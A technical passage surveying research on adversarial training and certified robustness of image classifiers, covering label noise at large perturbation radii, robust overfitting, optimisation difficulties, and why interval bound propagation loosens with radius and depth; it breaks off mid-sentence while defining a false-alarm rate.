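Wrong labels can't explain the CIFAR-10 results in the table. The fast gradient perturbations that fooled 90% of the images averaged 2.4% and 2.8% of the largest pixel value on the two networks. That is less than the common radius of 8/255, or 3.1%, and far too little to turn a cat into a dog, yet one network's error nearly doubled. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues offer a second explanation that fits better: overly perturbed images are unlike anything in the test data, so training only on them moves the network away from the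 images it will have to classify.

In a more recent experiment, a network trained on a mix of perturbed and ordinary images lost almost no accuracy. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) used the exact solver Reluplex to find counterexamples for a small MNIST network. The radius of 0.6 applies to the features entering the network's fully connected layer, so it isn't comparable with a pixel radius. Xu, Li and colleagues worked backwards from each altered set of features to an image that produces it. They made 200 such images from each of the digits 1, 3 and 6, and used half for training and half for testing.

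| | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on counterexamples | 94.98% | 0% |
| After | 94.89% | 99.65% |

Xu and colleagues did not check the labels systematically, remarking only that one altered 6 is noisy but still recognisable. Only 300 of the 10,000 training images (3%) were counterexamples, so accuracy on original images might hardly have changed even if many counterexamples had the wrong label. They trained only at radius 0.6, so the result doesn't show whether that radius was too large.

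### Label noise and robust overfitting

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, treat inherited labels as a form of label noise, the usual term for wrong labels in a training set. They define it as the share of the N training examples whose assigned label $\tilde{y}_i$ differs from the true label $y_i$:

$$p_e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(\tilde{y}_i \neq y_i)$$

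An image can be ambiguous, so the true label here is a probability distribution over classes. Suppose an image is certainly a 3, and an attack makes it 90% a 3 and 10% an 8. Every such image keeps the label 3 in the training set, so about 10% of those labels are wrong. This definition of label noise includes more than label-changing points, since 3 is still the most likely class in this example. Small changes can therefore add up to a lot of noise if they affect every training image.

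Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the noise in a set of attacked images:

$$p_e \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L} \;-\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M \;-\; \text{sampling error}$$

Here q is the data quality, the average probability that an unperturbed image's assigned label is right. L limits how fast that probability can change as the image changes, and σ_m and σ_M are the probability's smallest and largest curvature within the ball. At small radii the first term dominates, so the guaranteed noise grows with the radius, and it grows faster for ambiguous data.

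The bound is no use at large radii because its second term grows with the square of ε. The bound peaks at ε = (1 − q)σ_m/(Lσ_M) and falls to zero by twice that radius, although nothing suggests that the noise itself falls. When every original label is certain, q is 1 and the bound is never positive. The theorem therefore supports the claim that noise depends on the radius for slightly ambiguous images and small changes, but it does not cover clear 3s that an attack turns into 8s.

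Dong and colleagues use label noise to explain robust overfitting. During adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images often peaks partway through and then declines, even as the network continues to improve on its training images. Ordinary training shows a similar pattern when many labels are wrong. Several of their experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation:

- They attacked each of 5,000 training images once, kept the results fixed, and trained a network on them in the ordinary way. It overfitted clearly at a radius of 16/255, but not when they left the images unperturbed.
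- Gaussian noise caused no overfitting, even at 80/255.
- In full adversarial training, overfitting disappeared at small radii. At a fixed 8/255, it also weakened when they kept only the images that an ensemble of networks had classified most confidently.
- After about 1,000 epochs, the error of a large network on attacked test images began to fall again. Earlier work had seen this second fall in ordinary training, mostly with many wrong labels.

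The Gaussian control rules out the size of the perturbation alone as the cause. But unlike random noise, an attack adds patterns that a network associates with another class. Those patterns could conflict with the label inherited from the original image, even if a person still sees the same object. At 8/255, where the balls around CIFAR-10 images don't overlap, this explanation seems at least as likely as a real change in what the picture shows, though nobody asked people to label the attacked images.

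Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, prove that if the classes are well separated, the data are of good quality and the radius is small, infinitely many networks fit the attacked training data almost perfectly and still do well on attacked test data. Fitting the training data closely is therefore not harmful in itself. But the proof constructs these networks and doesn't show that training would find them.

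### Replacing the inherited label

If the inherited label is wrong, the obvious remedy is to replace it. Dong and colleagues first train one network against attacks in the usual way. They then train a second network on attacked images, using a mixture of the first network's predicted probabilities and the inherited label as the target:

$$\lambda \, f(x'; T) + (1-\lambda)\,\tilde{y}$$

The temperature T makes the first network's probabilities more or less even, and λ sets their weight. An automatic procedure chooses the values of T and λ that best predict the labels of a separate validation set. On CIFAR-10 it chose T = 1.47 and λ = 0.8, so the inherited label kept a weight of 0.2.

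The table gives accuracy at a perturbation radius of 8/255 under AutoAttack, a strong combination of attacks. "Best" is the highest value reached during training, and "last" is the value at the end.

| Dataset | Inherited labels, best | Inherited labels, last | Corrected labels, best | Corrected labels, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.35% | 41.42% | 49.05% | 48.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.79% | 19.75% | 26.36% | 26.24% |
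| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.20% | 15.40% | 18.29% | 18.39% |

The corrected labels almost eliminate the decline, but the gain over a network that stops training at the best moment is only 1.1 to 1.7 points. Standard accuracy at the end of training changes by less than half a point on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet and rises by 1.6 points on CIFAR-100.

Soft targets of this kind can also help even when the labels are right, because they discourage a network from becoming overconfident, so the gains don't prove that the labels were wrong. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires training an extra network, and that the choice of T and λ improves the labels on average but not image by image.

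The remedy also looks unsuitable for radii at which people see a different class, because the replacement labels come from a network that was itself trained on inherited labels. If an attack turns 3s into 8s during that training, the network learns to classify those 8s as 3s, and the second network then learns the same mistake from its high-confidence labels. For example, the certified MNIST network whose prediction stayed the same when one digit was changed into another would be a poor source of corrected labels.

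### When the optimiser gets stuck

Training at a large radius can also fail even if a good solution exists. In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) studied how the radius affects the search for good parameters. They proved that for any linear classifier there is a radius above which the loss is lowest when all the weights are zero, as in the one-dimensional case above. They observed similar behaviour in deep networks, although the proof doesn't extend to them.

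During the first 2,000 updates of a network trained on CIFAR-10, larger radii produced smaller gradients. The parameters also moved away from their random starting values more slowly, and the training error fell more slowly. In the last 2,000 updates, larger radii produced larger gradients instead. Gradients were close to zero in ordinary training, which means that the network had settled, but at large radii the parameters were still fluctuating when training ended.

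The late trouble arises because the attacked input depends on the parameters. A tiny change in the parameters can move the worst point in the ball from one side to the other, and the gradient then changes abruptly. If θ₁ and θ₂ are two settings of the parameters, and $L_{\theta\theta}$ and $L_{\theta x}$ limit how fast the gradient changes with the parameters and with the input, then

$$\|\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_1) - \nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\| \;\le\; L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\| + 2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$$

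In ordinary training, the perturbation radius ε is 0, so nearly identical parameters have nearly identical gradients. In adversarial training, the gradients can differ by up to $2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$ however close the parameters are, even if every label is correct.

Adversarial training can make a small network give the same answer for every image. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero for every input is immune to attack, so training tends to produce such dead neurons. If a whole layer dies, the layers after it receive the same input for every image, and the layers before it receive no gradient, so the network can't recover.

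Liu and colleagues found that starting with a radius of zero and raising it gradually helps, a schedule that bound-based methods also use. On MNIST at a final radius of 0.4, a linear increase reduced the error on unperturbed images from 1.56% to 1.06%, and the error under PGD from 8.58% to 6.69%. Under Square, an attack that doesn't use gradients, the error fell from 19.58% to 17.05%. A gradual increase also made training work over a wider range of learning rates. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the gains against attacks were mostly about a percentage point or less.

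Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) report a more severe failure in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*. When they trained a small MNIST network from random weights at radii above about 0.35, the loss on attacked training images barely fell. Changing the architecture, optimiser, learning rate or attack settings didn't help. But when they took a network trained at 0.3 and trained it for five more epochs at 0.4, the loss fell quickly. They also tried raising the radius from zero by 0.01 per epoch. The table shows accuracy on test images under PGD.

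| Training on MNIST | Unperturbed | Radius 0.3 | Radius 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 0.3 throughout | 98% | 91% | 15% |
| At 0.3, then at 0.4 | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| Gradual increase from 0 to 0.4 | 98% | 95% | 91% |

Starting from a network with only ordinary training did not work, so the starting weights had to be robust already. Shaeiri and colleagues plotted the loss along a straight line from the starting weights to the final ones. When training started from random weights, the curve lost its simple bowl shape as the radius grew, which makes it harder for gradient descent to reduce the loss. The curve was close to a simple bowl when training started from the weights trained at a radius of 0.3.

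### What the rescue says about the labels

The failed and successful runs at 0.4 used the same images, radius and inherited labels. Only the starting weights differed, so the loss failed to fall because of the optimiser, not because of wrong labels. Optimisation doesn't always fail at this radius, since Liu and colleagues trained their MNIST network from random weights at a constant 0.4 and got the 8.58% error above.

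Successful training at 0.4 doesn't show that the labels were right, though. In the human studies, changes of up to 0.4 turned many MNIST digits into others, so a network that keeps its answer throughout the ball on 90% of test images must often be wrong there. Better optimisation makes this problem worse because it produces networks that score well on the standard benchmark while making these mistakes, whereas a network that fails to train is obviously useless.

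The 90% may also be somewhat too high. The MNIST networks that Liu and colleagues trained at 0.4 made more than twice as many errors under the Square attack as under PGD. But Shaeiri and colleagues report that their 0.4 network withstood longer PGD attacks and several attacks that don't use gradients.

At a radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn every MNIST image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guess, whatever its starting weights. Yet a network that Shaeiri and colleagues first trained at 0.3 and then at 0.5 appeared to reach 80% accuracy under attack. Its accuracy fell to 30% when they ran PGD for 1,000 smaller steps, and to between 14% and 20% under another variant of the attack. The network had learned to defeat the weak attack they used in training. When they trained with a stronger attack, the loss stayed high.

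The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret. Continuing training from a radius of 8/255 to 16/255 raised accuracy under attack at 16/255 from 18% to 32%, but standard accuracy fell from 87% to 75%. Continuing to 32/255 gave only 16% accuracy under attack at that radius and 33% standard accuracy. A radius of 32/255 fails the half-distance test, so label-changing points probably contributed to the low accuracy. But Shaeiri and colleagues trained for only five extra epochs and did not tune the networks, so the optimiser may also have contributed.

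### A different radius for each example

Some methods adapt the radius to each training example. MMA (Ding et al., 2019) searches for the shortest perturbation that makes the network misclassify the example, then trains on the perturbed example. IAAT (Balaji et al., 2019) starts with as large a radius as possible and adjusts it according to whether PGD finds an error. Both keep the attacked input close to the network's class boundary, much as DeepFool does with a factor of 1.

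Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, replace the search with a formula:

$$\varepsilon_i = e^{\alpha d_i}\,\varepsilon$$

Here ε is the usual 8/255, and $d_i$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class of the unperturbed example minus the highest probability it gives to any other class. With α = 0.58, their setting for standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the radius ranges from about 4.5/255 for an example the network confidently gets wrong to about 14.3/255 for one it confidently gets right. Because large radii make optimisation harder, they train at 4/255 for the first 80 of 110 epochs and then apply the formula.

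| Training on CIFAR-10 (large network) | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius | 86.21% | 51.92% |
| MMA | 86.29% | 44.52% |
| Formula | 86.82% | 54.16% |

The formula also improved accuracy under attack by 3.8 points on SVHN and 1.8 points on Tiny-ImageNet, though it lowered standard accuracy on SVHN by 0.8 points. Some of the improvement may come from the 80 epochs at a small radius, which the fixed-radius baseline apparently did not have.

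These methods would prevent wrong labels only if the network's boundary were close to the one people see. Fakorede and colleagues aim instead to find harder attacks for examples the network already handles well. Their largest CIFAR-10 radius, 0.056, is still small enough to be fairly safe. But the same formula applied to the usual MNIST radius of 0.3 would give confident examples a radius of up to 0.54, which is enough to turn any digit uniformly grey. A network that has become too insensitive to changes would also be confident, so it would get the largest radii where they do the most harm.

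The radius for each example x excludes label-changing points only if it stays below ε*(x), the distance at which people change the label. None of the three methods measures that distance. Half the distance to the nearest training image of another class is easier to compute, but on MNIST that limit is too large to exclude label-changing points.

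## Why bounds loosen as the radius grows

Label-changing points affect both attack-based and bound-based training. Bound-based training also adds spurious violations, which come from the arithmetic used to compute a bound on the margin over a ball of inputs. Both problems become more likely as the radius grows.

### Interval arithmetic

IBP bounds each layer's values with a box. An ℓ∞ ball is already a box, so the first box is exact. Each later box contains every output the layer can produce from the previous box. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives the rules for computing these boxes.

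An affine layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights $W$ and adds a vector $b$. If $\mu$ contains the centres of the input intervals and $r$ their half-widths, the output intervals have

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ is $W$ with every minus sign removed. The signs drop out because the largest swing in an output comes from moving each input to whichever end pushes that output the same way. For a ReLU, IBP applies the function to both limits, so an interval from −0.3 to 1.3 becomes 0 to 1.3. The whole calculation costs about as much as two ordinary passes through the network.

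For a single neuron, each of these steps is exact, because some point in the layer's input box produces the upper limit. The error arises when the next layer combines several neurons, because IBP lets each one reach its limit regardless of the others, as in the earlier network that computed 3x and 2x separately.

Gowal and colleagues remove part of the error by merging the subtraction of scores into the last layer, though errors from earlier layers remain. Suppose a hidden neuron h lies between 1 and 2, the true class's score is 2h and the other class's score is h. Bounding the two scores separately gives a worst-case margin of 2 − 2 = 0. Subtracting first gives a margin of h, which is at least 1.

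### Linear relaxation of a ReLU

Linear relaxation has to approximate only the unstable neurons, since a neuron that is off throughout the ball is simply 0 and one that is on throughout equals its input. Let an unstable neuron's input $s$ range from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$. The graph of the ReLU bends at 0, and the lowest straight line that stays above it joins its two ends:

$$\text{ReLU}(s) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(s-l)$$

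Relaxing the exact version of the problem gives the same line. In *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, Kolter and Wong (2017) write each ReLU with a switch $t$ that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. The output can then be at most $ut$ and at most $s - l(1-t)$. Exact verification is slow because it has to find the right setting of every switch. If $t$ can take any value between 0 and 1, the largest output allowed is where the two limits meet, at $t = (s-l)/(u-l)$, and it lies on the line above.

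Any line through the origin with a slope from 0 to 1 stays below the ReLU, so it can serve as the lower line. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) compares the common options. Fast-Lin uses the slope $u/(u-l)$ again, while CROWN, another linear relaxation, uses a slope of 1 if $u$ is larger than $-l$ and a slope of 0 otherwise.

The verifier then works backwards. It writes the margin in terms of the last hidden layer. To get a lower bound on the margin, it replaces each neuron with its lower line if the neuron's weight is positive and its upper line if the weight is negative. It repeats this for each earlier layer until only the network's inputs are left, then fills in their limits. By that point it has summed each input's contributions through different neurons, so contributions of opposite sign have cancelled.

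### A network that is robust up to a radius of 1

Consider a network with one input, two hidden neurons and the margin

$$m(x) = \text{ReLU}(x+1) - \text{ReLU}(x+0.5)$$

The training example is at x = 0. When x is at least −0.5, both neurons are on and the margin is (x + 1) − (x + 0.5) = 0.5. Between −1 and −0.5, only ReLU(x + 1) is on, so the margin is x + 1, which reaches 0 at x = −1. The true worst margin at radius ε is therefore 0.5 for ε up to 0.5 and 1 − ε for ε between 0.5 and 1, so the network is robust at every radius below 1.

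For these radii, IBP puts ReLU(x + 1) between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and gives ReLU(x + 0.5) an upper limit of 0.5 + ε. The lower limit on the margin is then

$$(1-\varepsilon) - (0.5+\varepsilon) = 0.5 - 2\varepsilon$$

To produce this margin, x would have to be −ε in one neuron and ε in the other.

Linear relaxation avoids the contradiction. Up to a radius of 0.5, both neurons are always on, so the verifier subtracts x + 0.5 from x + 1 and gets exactly 0.5. At larger radii, ReLU(x + 0.5) is unstable. At 0.8, its input ranges from l = −0.3 to u = 1.3, so the upper line has a slope of 1.3/1.6 = 0.8125 and the margin satisfies

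$$m(x) \;\ge\; (x+1) - 0.8125\,(x+0.8) = 0.1875x + 0.35$$

The right-hand side is smallest at x = −0.8, where it equals 0.2, the true worst margin.

| Radius | True worst margin | IBP | Linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.1 | 0.2 |

IBP can certify the network only when the radius ε is below 0.25, and any alarm it raises for a radius between 0.25 and 1 is false. The slack in its bound is 2ε for radii up to 0.5 and 0.5 + ε for larger radii.

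Linear relaxation can raise false alarms too. It is exact at a radius of 0.8 only because the worst input lies at the end of the interval, where the upper line touches the ReLU. Adding 0.1 to the margin would make the network robust at every radius, with a true worst margin of 0.1 from a radius of 1 onwards. But at a radius of 1.2 both neurons are unstable, and Fast-Lin's lower bound on the margin is about −0.08. This is a false alarm, although the bound is much tighter than IBP's −1.6.

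### Which weights the extra loss pushes down

With two classes, cross-entropy is the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin. At a radius of 0.5, the original network's true worst margin is 0.5, which gives a worst-case loss of 0.474. IBP's lower bound on the margin is −0.5, which gives a loss of 0.974. More than half of the loss that training minimizes therefore comes from slack in the bound.

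To see what this does to the network, give each of its weights a name:

$$m(x) = v_1\,\text{ReLU}(w_1x+1) - v_2\,\text{ReLU}(w_2x+0.5)$$

All four weights start at 1. While they are positive and both neurons are on, the true worst margin and the IBP bound are

$$\text{true: } (v_1 - 0.5v_2) - \varepsilon\,|v_1w_1 - v_2w_2|$$

$$\text{IBP: } (v_1 - 0.5v_2) - \varepsilon\,(v_1w_1 + v_2w_2)$$

The true worst-case margin and the IBP bound both start from the margin at the centre and subtract a penalty proportional to the radius. The true penalty depends on the difference between the two routes from x to the margin, which is zero here. The IBP penalty adds the routes together. The next table shows how the IBP bound and its loss change with each weight at ε = 0.5.

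| Weight | Effect on margin at the centre | Effect through the IBP penalty | Derivative of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | 0 | −0.5 | 0.31 |
| $w_2$ | 0 | −0.5 | 0.31 |
| $v_1$ | 1 | −0.5 | −0.31 |
| $v_2$ | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.62 |

The penalty pushes all four weights down equally. Only $v_1$ still rises, because its effect on the margin at the centre outweighs the penalty. The input weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ don't affect that margin, so nothing opposes the penalty on them.

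If training halves both input weights, the IBP loss falls from 0.974 to 0.693, while the true worst-case loss stays at 0.474. Reducing the weights to 0 removes the slack, but the network then ignores its input. Even halving them moves the point where the margin reaches 0 from x = −1 to x = −2. If the correct class changes at −1, the network now confidently misclassifies inputs just below −1. The penalty restricts the network's response to its input even where that response does no harm, which papers describe as over-regularisation by loose bounds. This penalty grows with the radius.

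### Wider intervals and more unstable neurons

In a larger network, too, IBP's output intervals can only widen as the ball grows. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, prove that if one input box contains another, its output box contains the other's output box. Once IBP raises an alarm at some radius, it therefore raises one at every larger radius. (The slack itself can shrink at times, since the true worst margin also falls and a network may clip its outputs.)

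As long as every neuron stays on or stays off, all half-widths are proportional to ε, so doubling the radius doubles the slack. A neuron becomes unstable when the half-width of its input interval exceeds the distance from the interval's centre to 0. Under IBP, it can't become stable again at a larger radius, because the interval at a larger radius contains the interval at a smaller one.

Instability affects the two kinds of bound differently. A neuron that was off used to block all variation, and under IBP it now passes on an interval from 0 to u. A neuron that was on passes on a narrower interval than it would without the ReLU, since its lower limit stops at 0. Linear relaxation, by contrast, treated both neurons exactly while they were stable and now has to approximate them. Its upper line is furthest from the ReLU at s = 0. For an input interval with centre c and half-width r, the error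 there is

$$\frac{-ul}{u-l} = \frac{r^2-c^2}{2r}$$

For c = 0.5, the error is 0 at a half-width r of 0.5, 0.24 at 0.8 and 0.94 at 2. As r grows, the error approaches r/2, so for a very unstable neuron it grows roughly in proportion to the interval's width.

Jovanović and colleagues measured how much each approximation matters on an ordinarily trained MNIST network. For each method, they plotted the share of images certified at each radius and used the area under the curve to measure tightness.

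| Method | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 |
| hBox | 1.76 |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 |
| CROWN | 3.36 |

hBox gives an unstable neuron the same limits as IBP, 0 and u, but keeps linear expressions everywhere else. In the worked example it is exact up to a radius of 0.5 and as loose as IBP beyond that. Its advantage over IBP on the MNIST network must therefore come from keeping dependencies through affine layers and stable neurons. The further gain of Fast-Lin and CROWN comes from using sloping lines for unstable neurons. Both sources of looseness were substantial on this network.

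Few neurons are unstable in networks trained for robustness. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) cite earlier work that puts the share at about 1% for commonly studied networks and radii. They also compared the narrowest possible output intervals with IBP's on a small MNIST network trained with PGD or IBP at a radius of 0.05. The ratio of the two at very small radii predicted the ratio at larger ones with an average error of at most 0.5% up to 0.05 and 2.2% at 0.1. The gap between the true intervals and IBP's must therefore have grown almost in proportion to the radius over this range, with newly unstable neurons adding little.

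### How slack compounds with depth

Mao and colleagues define propagation tightness, τ, as the width of the smallest box that contains the network's outputs divided by the width of the IBP box. A value of 1 means that IBP is exact, and a value near 0 means that its intervals are far too wide. When the outputs are the margins, the smallest box shows exactly whether the network is robust, so τ measures how much precision IBP loses by working one layer at a time.

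They analyse deep linear networks, which have several layers but no ReLUs. If every input can change by ε, then the half-widths are

$$\text{smallest box: } |W_L \cdots W_2W_1|\,\varepsilon, \qquad \text{IBP: } |W_L| \cdots |W_2|\,|W_1|\,\varepsilon$$

The smallest box is computed by multiplying the weight matrices first and then taking absolute values, so positive and negative terms can cancel. IBP takes absolute values in every layer before multiplying, so nothing cancels. For the network that computes 3x − 2x, the smallest half-width is ε and IBP's is 5ε, so τ is 0.2. In the worked example with both neurons on, the true margin doesn't vary, so τ is 0.

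A simple case shows how the loss accumulates. Let every layer have two neurons and the weights

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Two such layers together double each input, so the smallest half-width is 2ε, while IBP gives 4ε. After four layers the two half-widths are 4ε and 16ε, and after six they are 8ε and 64ε. Each additional pair of layers halves τ.

Untrained networks lose tightness much faster, because their weights have random signs. For a two-layer linear network with $d$ hidden neurons and random Gaussian weights, Mao and colleagues compare the expected widths of the two boxes and obtain

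$$\tau(d) = \frac{\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma\!\left(\tfrac{d+1}{2}\right)}{d\;\Gamma\!\left(\tfrac{d}{2}\right)} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2d}}$$

Tightness τ falls with width because a sum of $d$ terms with random signs grows like $\sqrt{d}$, while the sum of their absolute values grows like $d$. With 500 hidden neurons, τ is about 0.056. For $L$ layers, τ is at most $\tau(d)^{\lfloor L/2 \rfloor}$, where $d$ is the width of the narrowest hidden layer, so seven layers at least 500 wide would have a τ below 0.0002. Mao and colleagues found the same pattern in untrained ReLU networks, where tightness fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. Rescaling the initial weights is a remedy for boxes that grow too large from layer to layer, but it leaves τ unchanged because it shrinks both boxes equally.

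Narrow layers also loosen the bounds. Suppose the data vary in only $k$ directions, and a linear network compresses each input to $k$ numbers and then reconstructs it. The network can reconstruct every data point perfectly, but the box that bounds its outputs is larger than the box of inputs. If the directions are random and the input has many dimensions, IBP multiplies the half-widths by about $2k/\pi$, while the smallest box containing the true outputs multiplies them by roughly the square root of that. For $k = 50$, the factors are about 32 and 5.6. Some of this growth would remain even without layer-by-layer errors, because an axis-aligned box is a poor fit for an input box that the network has rotated.

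### What it takes for intervals to be exact

IBP is exact on a two-layer linear network only if, for each input-output pair, all paths through the hidden layer have the same sign. Mao and colleagues call such a network propagation invariant. Networks without negative weights satisfy this condition, but so do some others. The worked example violates it because x raises the margin through one neuron and lowers it through the other.

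The condition is very restrictive. If a two-layer linear network has $d$ inputs, $d$ outputs and no zero weights, only $2d-1$ of the $d^2$ signs in its overall input-output matrix are free. With ten inputs and ten outputs, that is 19 out of 100. If brightening one pixel raises the scores for both the digits 3 and 8, brightening another pixel cannot raise one of these scores and lower the other, although such a pixel would be the most useful for telling the digits apart.

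Bound-based training moves networks towards this state. For deep linear networks, Mao and colleagues prove that a small gradient step that reduces the extra loss caused by the radius can't reduce τ. The proof assumes that all outputs have the same tightness and that the smallest box responds relatively little to changes in the weights. Their measurements on a four-layer convolutional ReLU network for CIFAR-10 agree with this result. The table also includes COLT, a certified training method that doesn't use interval bounds.

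| Training method | τ at radius 2/255 | τ at radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| COLT | 0.009 | 0.057 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 0.977 |

The IBP box is about 1,000 times too wide after PGD training at 2/255, but only about 2% too wide after IBP training at 8/255. Although slack generally grows with the radius for a fixed network, IBP training at a larger radius produces a network with a higher τ. The larger penalty forces the weights closer to the pattern that makes intervals exact, and this lowers the network's accuracy.

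Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP at a perturbation radius of 2/255. Tightness fell until the networks had 7 layers and then rose again, while the share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at 7 layers. They conclude that deeper networks fit the data less well, despite having more parameters, because they need so much regularisation to offset the loss of tightness.

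### Three points that no interval proof can cover

Training can make intervals almost exact, but some slack can be unavoidable in a network that classifies well. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, show this with just three points on a line: −2, 0 and 2, where only 0 belongs to class A. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so every radius below 1 is acceptable by the half-distance test. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can be robust at all three points for all of these radii, but interval arithmetic cannot prove this for any ReLU network, whatever its size or shape.

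The proof uses the two points where the classes meet, −1 and 1. If the network is robust at every radius below 1, its margin for class A is positive between these points and negative just outside them. The margin is continuous, so it must be 0 at both points. Mirman and colleagues prove that whenever a network gives the same output at two such points, interval arithmetic includes that output for some box strictly between them. So for some radius below 1, the interval for the ball around 0 includes a margin of 0, although no input in that ball produces it.

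They prove a stronger limit for networks with one hidden layer. The points sit 2 apart on a line with alternating classes, and the network must score exactly 1 or −1 at each of them. For any radius α up to 1, interval arithmetic can't prove robustness at radius α for a row of ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points. That is nine points at a radius of 0.5 and 25 at a radius of 0.1. The network needs another neuron each time the score changes direction, and a neuron that switches on partway along the line stays on for the rest of it. Many neurons are therefore on near the end of the row. Their slopes largely cancel in the true score, but their interval widths add up.

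### Why certifiable networks exist anyway

Baader and colleagues had earlier proved a result that seems to contradict this. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds on every box in the region are within δ of the function's minimum and maximum on that box. Intervals can therefore certify networks that approximate any continuous classifier.

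This is possible because slack depends on how a network computes a function, and different networks can compute the same one. The margin in the worked example can also be written as

$$m(x) = 0.5 - \text{ReLU}\big(0.5 - \text{ReLU}(x+1)\big)$$

This network gives the same margin as the previous one for every x, but x now reaches the output through a single path. At a radius of 0.8, the inner ReLU's output lies between 0.2 and 1.8, the outer one's between 0 and 0.3, and the margin between 0.2 and 0.5. IBP's bounds are exact here, so it no longer produces false alarms.

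For an arbitrary function, Baader and colleagues divide the range of outputs into thin horizontal slices. They build each slice from small bumps on a grid and clip the result at the slice's height. Clipping also limits the interval error in each slice, and only four slices can contribute to the error on any one box. A one-hidden-layer network can't clip a sum of neurons this way.

The two theorems are compatible because they fix the radius and the network in a different order. The three points show how. For a number $a$ from 0 up to but not including 1, let the margin for class A be

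$$m_a(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{x-a}{1-a}\right) - \text{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{-x-a}{1-a}\right)$$

Every such network is robust at all three points for every radius below 1. IBP certifies the points at −2 and 2 for all of these radii. Around 0, both ReLUs are off for radii up to $a$, so IBP is exact. For larger radii, IBP subtracts both ReLUs as if $x$ could be at both ends of the ball at once, so it can certify the network only up to a radius of $(1+a)/2$.

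| $a$ | Steepest slope | Certified radius at 0 | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 | 1 |

For any radius below 1, some value of $a$ gives a network that IBP can certify at that radius, but no single value works for all these radii. The true worst margin shrinks to 0 as the radius approaches 1, so a tolerance δ in Baader and colleagues' theorem that is small enough for one radius is too large for some radius closer to 1.

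Mirman and colleagues suggest that their results help explain why certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 60% when standard accuracy exceeded 95%. The three-point theorem seems a weak explanation because it applies only when proofs must work at every radius up to half the distance between classes. The common CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 is less than a third of that half-distance. The theorem on networks with one hidden layer covers smaller radii, but the networks in use have more layers.

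The difficulty of finding a certifiable network is a more likely cause. Baader and colleagues prove only that one exists, and offer no way to train it. Their construction also needs a grid over the whole input space, and for MNIST's 784 pixels, even two grid points per pixel would make 2⁷⁸⁴ points. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem from ReLU to most common activation functions, but its construction is also exponentially large. The paper also proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient construction exists. There is therefore no efficient general method for turning a network into one that intervals can certify, even if the network is already robust.

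## Checking how many alarms are false

When a verifier fails to certify an image, either the network makes a mistake somewhere in the ball or the bound is too loose. For a trained network and a fixed radius, four steps can usually show which:

1. Run the network on the unperturbed test images and set aside those it misclassifies.
2. Run a strong attack on the rest. If it finds a wrong answer, the image has a real error.
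3. Run a cheap sound verifier on the images that are left. If it finds a proof, the image is robust. If it doesn't, the image is still undecided.
4. Run a complete verifier on the undecided images. It returns a proof, an input that the network gets wrong, or nothing before the time limit.

An answer counts as wrong here if it differs from the label of the unperturbed input, so at a large radius people may agree with some of the network's "wrong" answers.

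A timeout leaves open whether an image has an adversarial example, so it is not an error. On one MNIST network, Tjeng and colleagues' complete verifier reached its limit of 1,200 seconds on 16.5% of the images. They then made the search easier by setting the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the second layer's to zero, and timeouts fell to 3.2%. The error rate with timeouts counted as errors fell from 30.8% to 18.3%, but the rate of errors actually found rose only from 14.4% to 15.0%. Zeroing the weights produced a different network, so this doesn't settle whether the images that originally timed out were robust, but it suggests that most were.

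An alarm is a correctly classified image that the cheap verifier can't certify. Images that the attack breaks count as alarms too, because no sound verifier can certify them. The false-alarm rate is the share of alarms in which the network is in fact robust. If there are A alarms, and the complete verifier proves R of them robust and times out on T, then

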